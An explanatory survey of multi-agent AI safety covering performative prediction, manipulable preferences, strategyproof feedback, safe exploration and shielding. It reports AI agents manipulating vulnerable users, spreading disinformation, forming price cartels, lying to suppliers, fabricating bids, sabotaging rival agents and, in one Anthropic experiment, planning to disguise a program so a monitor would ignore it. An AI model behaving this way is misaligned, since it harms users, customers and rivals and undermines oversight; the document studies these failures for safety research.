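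The method also requires the designer to know G, be able to set every agent's reward, and model what would have happened under the default. That model normally holds the other agents' actions fixed, so it leaves out what they would have learned from the agent's absence. If the designer has to use the agents' own records to judge their contributions, the agents have a reason to manipulate those records. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that rewarding agents by apparent contribution encourages free-riding, false claims of credit, and hiding work so that others cannot claim it.

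### Systems that change the people they predict

These repairs assume that the designer knows what the agents should try to achieve. Systems that serve people usually learn this from ratings, clicks or purchases, which the systems themselves can influence.

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues studied the simplest case in *Performative Prediction* (2020), where a system's predictions change the outcomes it is trying to predict. Suppose a news app has two equally large groups of readers and predicts how likely each is to click on a political story. It predicts 0.5 + θ for the first group and 0.5 − θ for the second, where θ is the number the app learns. Without the app's influence, the true probabilities would be 0.7 and 0.3. But the app shows readers more of what it expects them to like, which changes their habits, so the true probabilities become

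0.5 ± (0.2 + 0.2θ)

An app that retrains on recent clicks sets its next θ to 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from 0, θ moves to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues call this point *performatively stable* because retraining no longer changes anything. The app then predicts a 75 per cent click rate for the first group, which matches the group's actual rate.

If the choice of θ accounts for the app's own influence, the app's average squared error is lowest at θ = 1/3, not at the stable point.

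| App | Prediction for first group | True probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains until stable (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Minimises error including its own influence (θ = 1/3) | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The second app estimates the probabilities less accurately but has a lower prediction error, because it pushes readers towards more extreme habits, which are easier to predict. It shapes readers' habits as a LOLA agent shapes its opponent's learning. Which of the two apps results from minimising prediction error depends on whether the training method takes the app's influence on readers into account.

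Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the error function is smooth and strongly curved and people respond weakly enough to changes in the predictions. They also show that stable points are then close to the points that minimise error, and that the gap shrinks as people's response weakens. If people respond strongly, retraining may never settle. In the news app, the influence coefficient is 0.2, and retraining would fail to settle if it reached 1.

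Before training an agent, designers can check whether it might have an incentive to influence people. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw the environment as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a recommender that earns reward for clicks, one path runs from the choice of posts through the user's opinions to the clicks. The recommender may therefore have an *instrumental control incentive*, meaning that it can raise its reward by influencing the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues prove that there is no incentive without such a path, and that with one, the incentive exists in at least some environments that fit the diagram, so no test based on the diagram alone can do better.

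A designer can remove a recommender's incentive to change a user's opinions by rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In a causal diagram, this removes the path from the recommender's decision to its reward that runs through the user's opinions. The recommender's posts may still change those opinions by accident. The diagrams cover a single decision, such as the choice of one policy, and the designer has to know which arrows to draw.

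### Which preferences count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the AI does. "Maximise the person's reward" is then ambiguous, because the designer must decide which of the person's reward functions to use when evaluating outcomes.

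For example, suppose a reader initially rates long articles 6 and outrage clips 1. After ten clips, the reader's taste changes, and they rate clips 9 and articles 2 from then on. A recommender will choose either 100 articles or 100 clips. If it chooses articles, the reader's taste stays the same.

| Preferences used for scoring | Total for articles | Total for clips | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
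| Those at the start | 600 | 100 | Ignores later changes, even ones the reader welcomes |
| Those at the time of viewing | 600 | 820 | Rewards the system for changing the reader |
| Those at the end | 600 | 900 | Rewards such changes even more |
| Those the reader would have had without the system | 600 | 100 | Requires a model of a life without the system |

Using the totals also requires assuming that a 9 from the changed reader is worth more than a 6 from the original one, and nothing in the ratings justifies that assumption.

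Scoring by initial preferences looks safest here, but it would be wrong for a music tutor whose pupil wants to learn to enjoy opera. The fourth option has the same problem as the visitor at the gate, since someone has to decide what the person would have learned without the system. A *myopic* system, which optimizes only for the next rating, would start with articles. It can still change people by accident, and it would never recommend a difficult first lesson that leads to something better.

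Carroll and colleagues examine eight ways of defining a system's goal and find that each either allows influence that people would not want or is too cautious. One of the cautious definitions permits only policies that a person would prefer to inaction under every set of preferences they might come to have, so a system that follows it may be unable to do much.

This problem arises only if people change in response to the system, but they don't have to anticipate anything, and most of them don't have to be easy to influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating the others properly. A test on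 a random sample of users could easily miss this manipulation.

Jaques attributes a broader effect to the same static view of users, arguing that language models distort how people write and communicate.

### People who misreport what they want

People can also learn how a system uses their feedback, and then report whatever gets them the result they prefer. Suppose three residents tell a delivery robot how fast it should drive on their street, and it drives at the average. Their preferred speeds are 3, 4 and 8 km/h, so if they answer honestly, it drives at 5 km/h. The third resident can say 17 instead, which raises the average to 8.

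If the robot uses the median, honest answers give 4, and nobody gains by lying. The third resident can report any number above 4 without changing the result, and a number below 4 would only slow the robot down. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. The median is strategyproof when the options lie on a line and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that, without such structure, if a deterministic voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and no single person dictates the result, somebody will sometimes gain by voting dishonestly.

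In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Thomas Kleine Buening, Jiarui Gan and colleagues apply this reasoning to how developers train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward function to their choices. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods, including those designed to respect differing preferences, are not strategyproof, and that a single dishonest rater can make the trained model arbitrarily bad for the group.

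"Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" proves that, in the worst case, any method that gives raters no incentive to misreport their preferences (a strategyproof method) does k times worse than the best policy for the group, where k is the number of raters. With three raters, the group might get only a third of the possible benefit. The paper's method estimates a reward function for each rater, takes the median of each parameter, and treats uncertain estimates pessimistically. It is approximately strategyproof, and its result approaches the best policy as raters and data increase, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

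The worst case may be rare, and most paid raters have little reason to care how a model turns out. The risk is greater when raters have a stake in the result, as with sellers who rate a shopping assistant or political groups who rate answers about an election. These raters don't need to understand the algorithm. If they can see how the system changes after their feedback, they can learn by trial and error which false ratings help them.

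### Training models to win an audience

Batu El and James Zou tested what competition does to language models in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Another language model simulated an audience of people, who chose between competing messages. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In a second version, the models also learned from the audience's stated reasons. The table gives the main results.

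| Task | Gain in success | Rise in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning an election | 4.9% larger share of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Attracting readers on social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The misconduct increased even though the instructions told the models to be truthful. For disinformation on social media, the rate nearly tripled.

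El and Zou attribute this to competition, and their title refers to a process in which everyone sacrifices other values to keep up. But the simulated audience did not learn, so there is a simpler possible explanation. The models were rewarded for popularity with a fixed audience that liked some false messages, so they learned to write them. A single model trained on the audience's ratings, with no rival, might do the same. To measure how much competition adds, researchers could train one group of models on ratings of single messages and another on contests, using the same audience for both.

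### Vending machines in competition

In 2026, a closely watched test of competing AI agents was a simulation by Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and deals with suppliers, some of them dishonest. In the *Arena* version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 round, the models knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. The instructions tell each model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, and the score does not include honesty.

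In that round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. According to Reece (2026), who summarises press coverage of the experiment, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

Sol's move follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, to simplify, that 30 customers each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine, and split evenly across the machines if prices are the same.

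| Prices | Sol's profit | Each rival's profit | Customers pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 | $64.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the rivals $2.15 | $19.20 | $0 | $64.20 |
| All charge $1.51 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $45.30 |

The agreement is fragile if each seller maximises its own profit, but it holds if they all maximise the combined profit, and customers then pay $19.20 more than they would at $1.51. A designer who wants an honest seller in a competitive market wants to avoid both the lie and the cartel, and neither reward specifies this.

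Earlier rounds show how much the model's own training matters. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena in early 2026. In April, Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as claiming that GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in the comparison, but if the account is right, winning did not require misconduct.

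Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 traces some of the misconduct to Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, which Anthropic found had contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8, which did not show the same misconduct but earned less in the single-player version.

| Model | Final balance, high effort | Final balance, maximum effort |
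|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Anderson writes that the Arena misconduct disappeared in Opus 4.8, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors. The misconduct returned with a later model, Claude Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it was the only model to initiate price collusion when competing with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate that competitor's prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

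Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behaviour. Yet TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in a vending machine simulation, Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids, ignored refunds and broke truces, the last of which is possible only when there are rivals.

### Would one agent have done the same?

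*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the written reward in a way the designer did not intend, and it can happen with only one agent. It explains much of the evidence from the vending machines. A model can lie to suppliers and refuse refunds even in the single-player version, because the score is based on money, not honesty. A better reward for the single agent would address this regardless of who else is in the market.

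Cartels and broken truces require other agents, but those agents may not have to learn. Sol would have profited from undercutting even if its rivals had been simple programs that accepted and kept to any proposed minimum price. Andon Labs could test whether the rivals' adaptation makes misconduct worse by replaying a match with the rivals' behaviour frozen, but the published accounts don't include such a comparison.

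Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, considers agents that each optimise a measurable stand-in for their real goal, and describes five ways other agents can cause this to fail.

| Class | What happens | Example | What the other agents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several agents together push a system to a point where their measures stop tracking their goals | Two pricing programs drive up the price of a book | To be present |
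| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Agents flood a shared job queue | To be present |
| Adversarial optimisation | An opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model of the opponent | Sol's minimum price | To predict the victim |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent plants false evidence or hides true evidence | An agent disguises its program as a rival's | To know what the victim looks at |
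| Goal co-option | An opponent controls the system that the victim runs on or relies on | An agent shuts others out of a shared server | To have access |

The book example comes from the biologist Michael Eisen, who noticed in 2011 that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for an ordinary textbook. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. The price rose by about 27 per cent in each cycle, which would take a $100 book past $20 million after 52 cycles. Neither program learned anything, and either would have set a sensible price beside a seller with a fixed price.

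The other three examples that don't involve Sol come from Anthropic's experiments. In one experiment, agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. In another experiment, three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different language, without knowing about each other, and they began to sabotage one another. A copy of Opus 4.6 planned to make its version identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. Others locked their rivals' accounts.

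Each instruction in the conversion experiment was harmless, and a lone agent would have done the work. The goals clashed only when the agents shared a server, so reward hacking by one agent does not explain the conflict. The outcome still depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle.

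The right fix depends on the kind of failure. Manheim notes that limiting how hard an agent optimises, for example by having it choose at random among fairly good actions, can stop it from exploiting others. But such limits don't stop opponents from exploiting the agent. Opus 4.8 had a similar weakness. Anthropic reports that without the training that had made the model's predecessor dishonest, Opus 4.8 was easier to scam and negotiated worse deals with other agents. Anthropic was still working on training to improve the model's business skills without making it dishonest.

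## Safe exploration when others are also exploring

Even with a well-chosen reward, an agent has to try actions before it knows what they do. Most methods for safe exploration treat everything outside the agent as fixed, but other learners in the environment will be trying new actions at the same time.

### Three promises to a single agent's designer

The proofs for most exploration algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption is false for many machines. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot take off again. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) restricts the agent to policies that preserve a way to return home. The agent does not know the transition rules, but it has a belief that assigns a probability to each possible set of rules. Its operator may recall it at any time. A policy is *δ-safe* if some return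 policy would then bring the agent home with probability at least δ, averaged over the belief and the time of recall.

The same return policy must work under all the possible rules. Suppose a robot enters a room with two exits and knows that one leads to a trap, but not which one. Whichever exit is the trap, the other leads home, but the robot has only an even chance of choosing it.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so they use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. This condition replaces the belief with the average of the possible rules and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. For example, suppose a step home succeeds for certain under one set of rules and with probability 0.6 under another, and the two are equally likely. The true chance of success is 0.8, but a penalty of 0.2 lowers it to 0.6, so the method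 would reject the step at δ = 0.7. A later method, in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), similarly certifies a state as safe only if there is a path from it back to the starting set.

In Moldovan and Abbeel's model, the environment's rules are unknown but fixed. The model can represent a caretaker who locks a door at random one time in ten, but not one who starts locking it because the robot keeps leaving it open, unless the state includes what the caretaker has learned.

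In a constrained MDP, the promise is that the agent's expected discounted cost stays within a limit:

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ limit

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at each step under policy π. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced a training algorithm, CPO, that aims to respect the limit at every update and not only at the end. It keeps each new policy close to the old one, so that data from the old policy give a good estimate of the new policy's cost. The update with the full theoretical guarantee takes steps too small for practical use, so CPO approximates it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO as bounding the worst-case violation at each update. The estimate assumes that everyone else will go on behaving as they did when the agent collected the data.

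A *shield* gives the strictest guarantee because it rules out unsafe states rather than making them rare. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) defines a shield as a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state, so that an agent never reaches an unsafe state if it starts in a state from which safety is achievable and takes only those actions. The agent can learn by any method within those limits.

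The program that computes a shield considers only whether each outcome is possible, not how likely it is. The shield therefore stays valid when other learners change how often they make each move, as long as the model includes every move they might make. It can fail the first time one of them makes a move that the model gave zero probability.

### Costs that depend on everyone

With several agents, the constrained MDP becomes a *constrained Markov game*. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba et al., 2021) gives each agent its own costs and limits. An agent's immediate cost depends only on the state and its own action, but its total cost depends on every agent's policy, because all agents affect which states come next. In the paper's example, a car that runs a red light may not endanger any pedestrians itself, but the traffic it causes may soon lead other cars to endanger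 them.

Whether a policy is allowed depends on what the other agents do. Suppose two robots charge from a circuit that can supply 10 amps, and each currently draws 4. Each robot calculates that it could draw 6 while the other draws 4. If both increase to 6, they draw 12 amps in total and overload the circuit, even though each calculation was correct when the robot made it.

A *constrained Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies that satisfies the constraint and in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy while still satisfying the constraint. If both robots want as much current as possible, every split that adds up to 10 is such an equilibrium, including 9 and 1. A proof that the robots reach an equilibrium therefore does not show how fairly they share the circuit.

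Agents can sometimes reach such an equilibrium without coordinating. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) proves this for certain *potential games*, in which a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its own strategy. The players start from a combination of strategies that satisfies the shared constraints, then update them simultaneously without communicating. But each player needs feedback on the shared constraints as well as on its own payoff, and a company may not be able to see how much of a shared limit its competitors are using.

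### How long a cost certificate lasts

Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a designer has certified that a trained agent's expected discounted cost is 4, which is 1 below the limit of 5. Under the bound derived earlier for drifting agents, a shift of d in the others' joint policy raises the cost by at most d/(1 − γ)², or 100d. The certificate therefore covers shifts of up to 0.01. Using the exact maximum instead of the simpler bound only raises this to 0.011.

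If the others' joint policy drifts by at most 0.001 a week, the certificate remains valid for ten weeks, after which the cost has to be measured again. The allowed shift is smaller for agents that plan further ahead. With γ = 0.99, a certified cost of 40 and a limit of 50 leave the same proportion of slack, but the simple bound covers a shift of only 0.001.

Training tends to use up the slack. If riskier behaviour earns more reward, an agent that maximises reward under a cost limit of 5 will usually end up with a cost close to 5, and the certificate then covers almost no shift. A designer who wants a slack of 1 has to train with a limit of 4 and accept the lower reward.

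The way-home guarantee weakens similarly. If the others' behavior shifts by at most d in every state, each step of the trip out and back has at most a d chance of going differently from before. Over a trip of up to 50 steps, the probability of getting home therefore falls by at most 50d. A robot certified at 0.95 still has at least a 0.9 chance of getting home if d is at most 0.001.

### Two robots and one parcel

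Two robots face each other in a narrow corridor, separated by one square that holds a parcel. Each can advance or wait. Each robot has a shield computed from a model in which the other robot stands still. Advancing is safe in both models, so both shields permit it, and the robots advance at the same time and collide.

This failure requires only a second robot that moves, but learning changes how often it happens. If both robots are exploring and each independently advances 10 per cent of the time, they collide 1 per cent of the times they face each other. Once both have learned that the parcel is worth having and advance 90 per cent of the time, that rises to 81 per cent.

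Brorholt and colleagues give an abstract version of the same mistake. Each shield has access only to its own robot's position, and the designer has to decide which positions count as safe. The middle square is safe for some positions of the other robot but not for all of them. Requiring a square to be safe for every position of the other robot prevents the collisions that can happen when shields require safety for only some positions.

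Suppose the team earns 10 if robot 1 fetches the parcel and 6 if robot 2 does. The possible arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Robot 1 may | Robot 2 may | Collision possible? | Best team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each shield treats the other robot as stationary | advance or wait | advance or wait | yes | 10 |
| Each shield allows for any move by the other | wait | wait | no | 0 |
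| Robot 2's shield makes it wait, and robot 1's shield relies on this | advance or wait | wait | no | 10 |
| One central shield for both | advance or wait, but not advance together | the same | no | 10 |

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a two-agent example with the same structure. In it, shields that guard against every possible move by a teammate rule out the best joint action, even though that action is safe.

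In the corridor, a worst-case shield at least lets each robot wait, but in other settings no such shield exists. Brorholt and colleagues describe a line of cars in which each car must stay between 0 and 200 metres behind the car in front. A car in the middle has no worst-case shield because it cannot stop the car behind from hitting it. After a collision, both cars come to a standstill and neither driver can control them, so the car in the middle can no longer guarantee its distance from the car ahead.

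In recent tests by Adalat and colleagues, this problem arose in three of six standard multi-agent tasks, where no set of independent shields could enforce the safety rule they had chosen. In one of these tasks, agents lay paths across a grid, and each has a reserved route that must stay clear. An agent cannot stop a teammate from blocking its route, so none of its actions is safe with every possible teammate.

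### One central shield

A central shield checks all agents' proposed actions together and blocks only the unsafe combinations. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Ehlers and colleagues (2021) compared it with *factored* shields, which each monitor only some of the agents at any moment. Both kept the agents safe during learning, and the factored shields scaled better to larger numbers of agents.

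The central shield permits the most behaviour, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute one for three cars, the first of which they did not control. They stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3 per cent complete. They then reduced the maximum distance from 200 metres to 50. With this change, computing the central shield took 78 minutes, while computing separate shields for the individual cars took 3 seconds.

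A central shield also has to receive every agent's proposed action before any agent moves, and every agent has to obey the shield. A warehouse owner can arrange this for a fleet of robots. On a public road, cars from different manufacturers would need a common controller and a fast, reliable connection to it.

### Shields that rely on promises

The separate shields in the car experiment avoid the worst-case problem through *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which engineers developed to check large programs one component at a time. Each component has a proof of the form "if the others do A, this one does G". If the proofs together show that every assumption holds, the whole system is safe.

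In the line of cars, the rearmost car's shield guarantees that it will never hit the car in front, without relying on any car behind it. The next car's shield can then rule out a collision from behind and guarantee its own distance to the car ahead, and so on up the line. Computing a shield for the full 200-metre range took 6.5 seconds, and Brorholt and colleagues reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. They saw no safety violations when they evaluated the trained policies. The cars don't need to communicate on the road, because the shields already make each car responsible for its distance to the car ahead.

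The same structure can remove nonstationarity from training. Once collisions from behind are impossible, a car's experience depends only on the cars ahead of it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore train the cars one at a time from front to back. When a car starts to learn, the cars ahead have finished learning, so their policies no longer change. They prove that each car encounters the same distribution of situations in training as it will with the finished team. However, each car optimises only its own objective, so the team may perform worse than it could have if the cars had learned together.

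This method requires an order in which no promise depends on a later one, and many tasks have no such order. If robots 1 and 2 rely on each other, a careless proof can be circular. For example, each robot in the corridor might advance because it expects the other to wait.

Adalat and colleagues let agents rely on each other's promises by checking all the promises together. They call a set of promises, one per agent, a *contract*. Their algorithm starts with every state of the system, including a record of whether each agent has kept its promise so far, and removes any state in which an agent has broken its promise. It then removes any state from which the agents cannot each have a set of permitted actions such that every combination leads to a remaining state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. If the starting state remains and the promises together imply the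 overall safety rule, the algorithm certifies the contract. The reasoning is no longer circular because it proceeds through time. If all agents have kept their promises so far, every permitted combination of actions keeps them for one more step.

In one of their tasks, an agent's route back depends on other agents. Two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a runner passes through to a goal. Until somebody reaches the goal, the runner must always have a route back. Independent shields have to allow for the holders walking away, so they keep the runner out of the doorways, and it can never reach the goal. With a contract in which the holders promise to stay on their plates, the runner can go through.

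Suitable contracts can be rare. The table gives the number that a limited search considered and the number it certified.

| Task | Contracts considered | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Following cars | 12,001 | 22 |
| Laying paths on a grid | 4,097 | 81 |
| Trains on a single track | 4,097 | 337 |
| Collecting food together | 4,097 | 390 |
| Warehouse deliveries | 1,369 | 16 |
| Holding doors for a runner | 2 | 1 |

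During training, a separate algorithm tries different certified contracts and gradually favours those that bring the team the most reward. The reward under a contract changes as the agents learn, so the algorithm gives older results less weight. These changes affect reward but not safety, because every contract in the collection is safe and the agents switch contracts only between episodes. In the three tasks where independent shields could work, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using those shields, and nearly as much as a centrally controlled team with a central shield. Adalat and colleagues ran each setting only three times, and their theory does not guarantee that the algorithm settles on the best contract.

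All six tasks are cooperative, and the same developers control every agent. When agents belong to different companies, it is unclear who would enforce the promise. In the corridor, robot 2 gets no reward for waiting, so if it learns only from its own reward and has no shield of its own, nothing makes it wait. The proof for robot 1 then no longer guarantees safety, even if it was checked carefully.

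### Taking turns to update

Unlike shields, MACPO needs no model of the environment. The method, by Gu and colleagues, extends CPO to several agents that share one reward. The agents update one at a time, in a random order, so that each can account for the changes already made. This avoids the problem of the two charging robots.

Their analysis rests on this inequality for agent i's expected cost:

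J^i(new) ≤ J^i(old) + L^i + ν (KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_n)

Here L^i is the estimated effect of agent i's own change of policy, and KL_h is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between agent h's old and new policies in the state where they differ most. KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The factor ν is 4γM/(1 − γ)², where M is the largest cost advantage, the most an action can change agent i's expected cost compared with its usual behaviour.

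With γ = 0.9 and M = 1, ν is 360. If robot 3 has a slack of 1, the KL terms of the robots that update before it can add up to at most 1/360, or about 0.003. That lets one robot shift its probabilities for two actions from 50:50 to about 54:46. If robot 1 uses the whole allowance, robot 2 cannot change its policy at all in that round. The agents therefore need to share an order of updates, the details of earlier changes, and everyone's remaining slack.

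Gu and colleagues state that, with exact calculations and a safe starting point, every update keeps every agent within its limits and never lowers the team's reward. But the inequality as printed in 2021 can fail. Suppose robot 1's only action is to wait, and it incurs a cost of 1 at every step after robot 2 locks it in a storeroom. Because robot 1 has only one action, its cost advantages are zero, so L^i and ν are also zero, and the inequality implies that nothing robot 2 does can raise robot 1's cost. Yet if robot 2 starts to lock it in with probability 0.01 per step, robot 1's expected cost rises from 0 to about 0.83 with γ = 0.9.

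The gap arises because L^i leaves out the direct effect of the other agents' policy changes. A valid bound would use the cost advantages of joint actions under everyone's new policies. Each agent would then have to check how its own change affects every other agent's costs, which requires more coordination than the published procedure.

The practical version of MACPO approximates the theory with neural networks. It can exceed a safety limit, and when it does, it takes a step to reduce the cost. Gu and colleagues tested it on simulated robots with different agents controlling different limbs, using five runs per task. MACPO and a simpler variant quickly learned to meet the safety limits, even from unsafe starting policies, while three methods without constraints largely violated them. Neither safe method got more reward than the best unconstrained one. These results are encouraging for teams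 trained together, but the experiments did not test what happens if one limb's controller keeps learning on its own.

### Exploring without freezing up

Safety limits can also stop a team from discovering how to do its task. If several agents have to meet at the same place to earn any reward, a cautious team may never get there. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by rewarding agents for unfamiliar observations. In the simplest form, an agent receives a bonus of 1 the first time it makes a given observation in an episode, 1/2 the second time and 1/3 the third. The more common approach of encouraging agents to act at random makes it harder to stay within a safety limit.

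The method also penalises cost, with a weight that rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. In one version each agent has its own limit, and in another the team shares one.

Aydeniz and colleagues tested their method on a task where 6 to 10 rovers must avoid collisions while gathering at points of interest. They report that it reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 50 per cent compared with a method that has no safety constraint, and the two methods did about equally well at the task. In a test with six rovers, a method with constraints but no exploration bonus had slightly fewer collisions than theirs but did much worse at the task. With more rovers, one shared limit worked better than separate limits.

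Three further tasks included an adversary that was learning at the same time. In two of them, agents with constraints but no bonus for new observations often stood still to avoid collisions and failed the task. Agents with the bonus did better at both the task and safety. This is rare evidence about safe exploration against an opponent that learns, but the results are averages over ten runs, and the method does not guarantee that any given policy is safe.

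### A guarantee for opponents that learn together

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for two opponents in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The players share a limit on their combined cost and do not know the transition rules. *Regret* measures how far their play falls short of a constrained Nash equilibrium, and *violation* is the total amount by which they exceed the limit. After T episodes, both are at most of the order of

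(|X| + |Y|) L √(T(|A| + |B|))

where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of states for the two players, |A| and |B| the numbers of actions, and L the number of steps per episode.

The total violation can keep growing, but the average over T episodes shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. If each player has 10 states and 4 actions and an episode has 10 steps, the bound on the total is about 566√T, assuming the formula's omitted constant is 1. The combined cost of an episode cannot exceed 20, so the bound is uninformative until T reaches about 800. It guarantees an average violation below 0.2 per episode only after about 8 million episodes.

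The total also lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. If the limit is 5, and half the episodes come in at 2 and half at 8, the violation is zero. This may be acceptable for a budget of fuel or money, but a robot's caution in later episodes does not help a person it has already injured.

The result applies less to independent learners than it may appear to, because one algorithm updates both players and neither player's actions affect the other's states. The players affect each other only through the reward and the shared constraint. Ding and colleagues also assume that the costs vary randomly around a fixed average. They note that if the constraint can change adversarially, no algorithm can keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than T, even against an opponent with a fixed policy. A player that runs the algorithm alone could face this impossible case, because an opponent that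 varies its use of the shared budget changes how much is left.

### Which promises hold with which agents

The table assumes that fixed agents act only on the present state, and that drifting agents shift by at most d in every state.

| Promise | Others fixed | Others drifting slowly | Others may do anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way home with probability δ | holds if the belief covers their behaviour | weakens by at most d per step of the trip | holds only if nobody can block the route |
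| Expected cost below a limit | holds, within the method's approximation error | holds while the slack is at least d/(1 − γ)² | holds only if the designer certified the cost against every policy |
| Shield that models only the others' present moves | holds | can fail at the first new move | fails |
| Shield that models every possible move | holds | holds | holds, but may not exist |
| Shields that rely on promises | hold if the others keep their promises | hold while the others keep their promises | fail |

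Joint methods such as MACPO do not fit in the table because they cover agents that change together under one procedure. An agent outside the team that learns separately counts as part of the environment, so the team also needs slack for that agent's changes.

Best-responding agents belong in the last column unless the designer can rule out some of their policies, because a small change in one agent's behaviour can reverse theirs. Physical limits are the most dependable way to rule policies out. If a speed governor keeps every robot in the building below walking pace, the designer can build a shield around that limit, which holds whatever the robots learn. The shield may then permit some actions in situations where it would otherwise have to block them all.

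## Testing a guarantee against agents trained to respond to it

A speed governor limits what other agents can do, so a designer can rely on that limit in a safety proof. Most of what other agents might do has no such limit, so the designer has to test the cases that no proof covers. Some of the agents in the test should learn from the tested agent's behavior, because its likely partners may change once they have seen how it behaves.

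### Four designs

| Design | What a bad result shows | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the agent and train others to make it fail | Agents that learn this much can break the guarantee | Better attackers, and changes in the agent once it learns again |
| Let all the agents learn together | Ordinary learning can lead to the failure | Other training runs, and deliberate attacks |
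| Vary how fast the others learn and how many there are | Whether the failure depends on learning or on numbers | Speeds and numbers outside the tested range |
| Give the same task to one agent and to a group | The group fails more often than a single agent | Anything the agents would learn later |

Freezing the agent helps the attacker, which then faces fixed rules and can use any standard learning algorithm. The tester has to choose what to reward. For example, the tester could train a rival against the delivery robot that always backs off when something blocks its way. Rewarding the rival for every collision searches for the worst that anyone could make the robot do, while rewarding it only for its own deliveries tests whether ordinary competition would lead to collisions.

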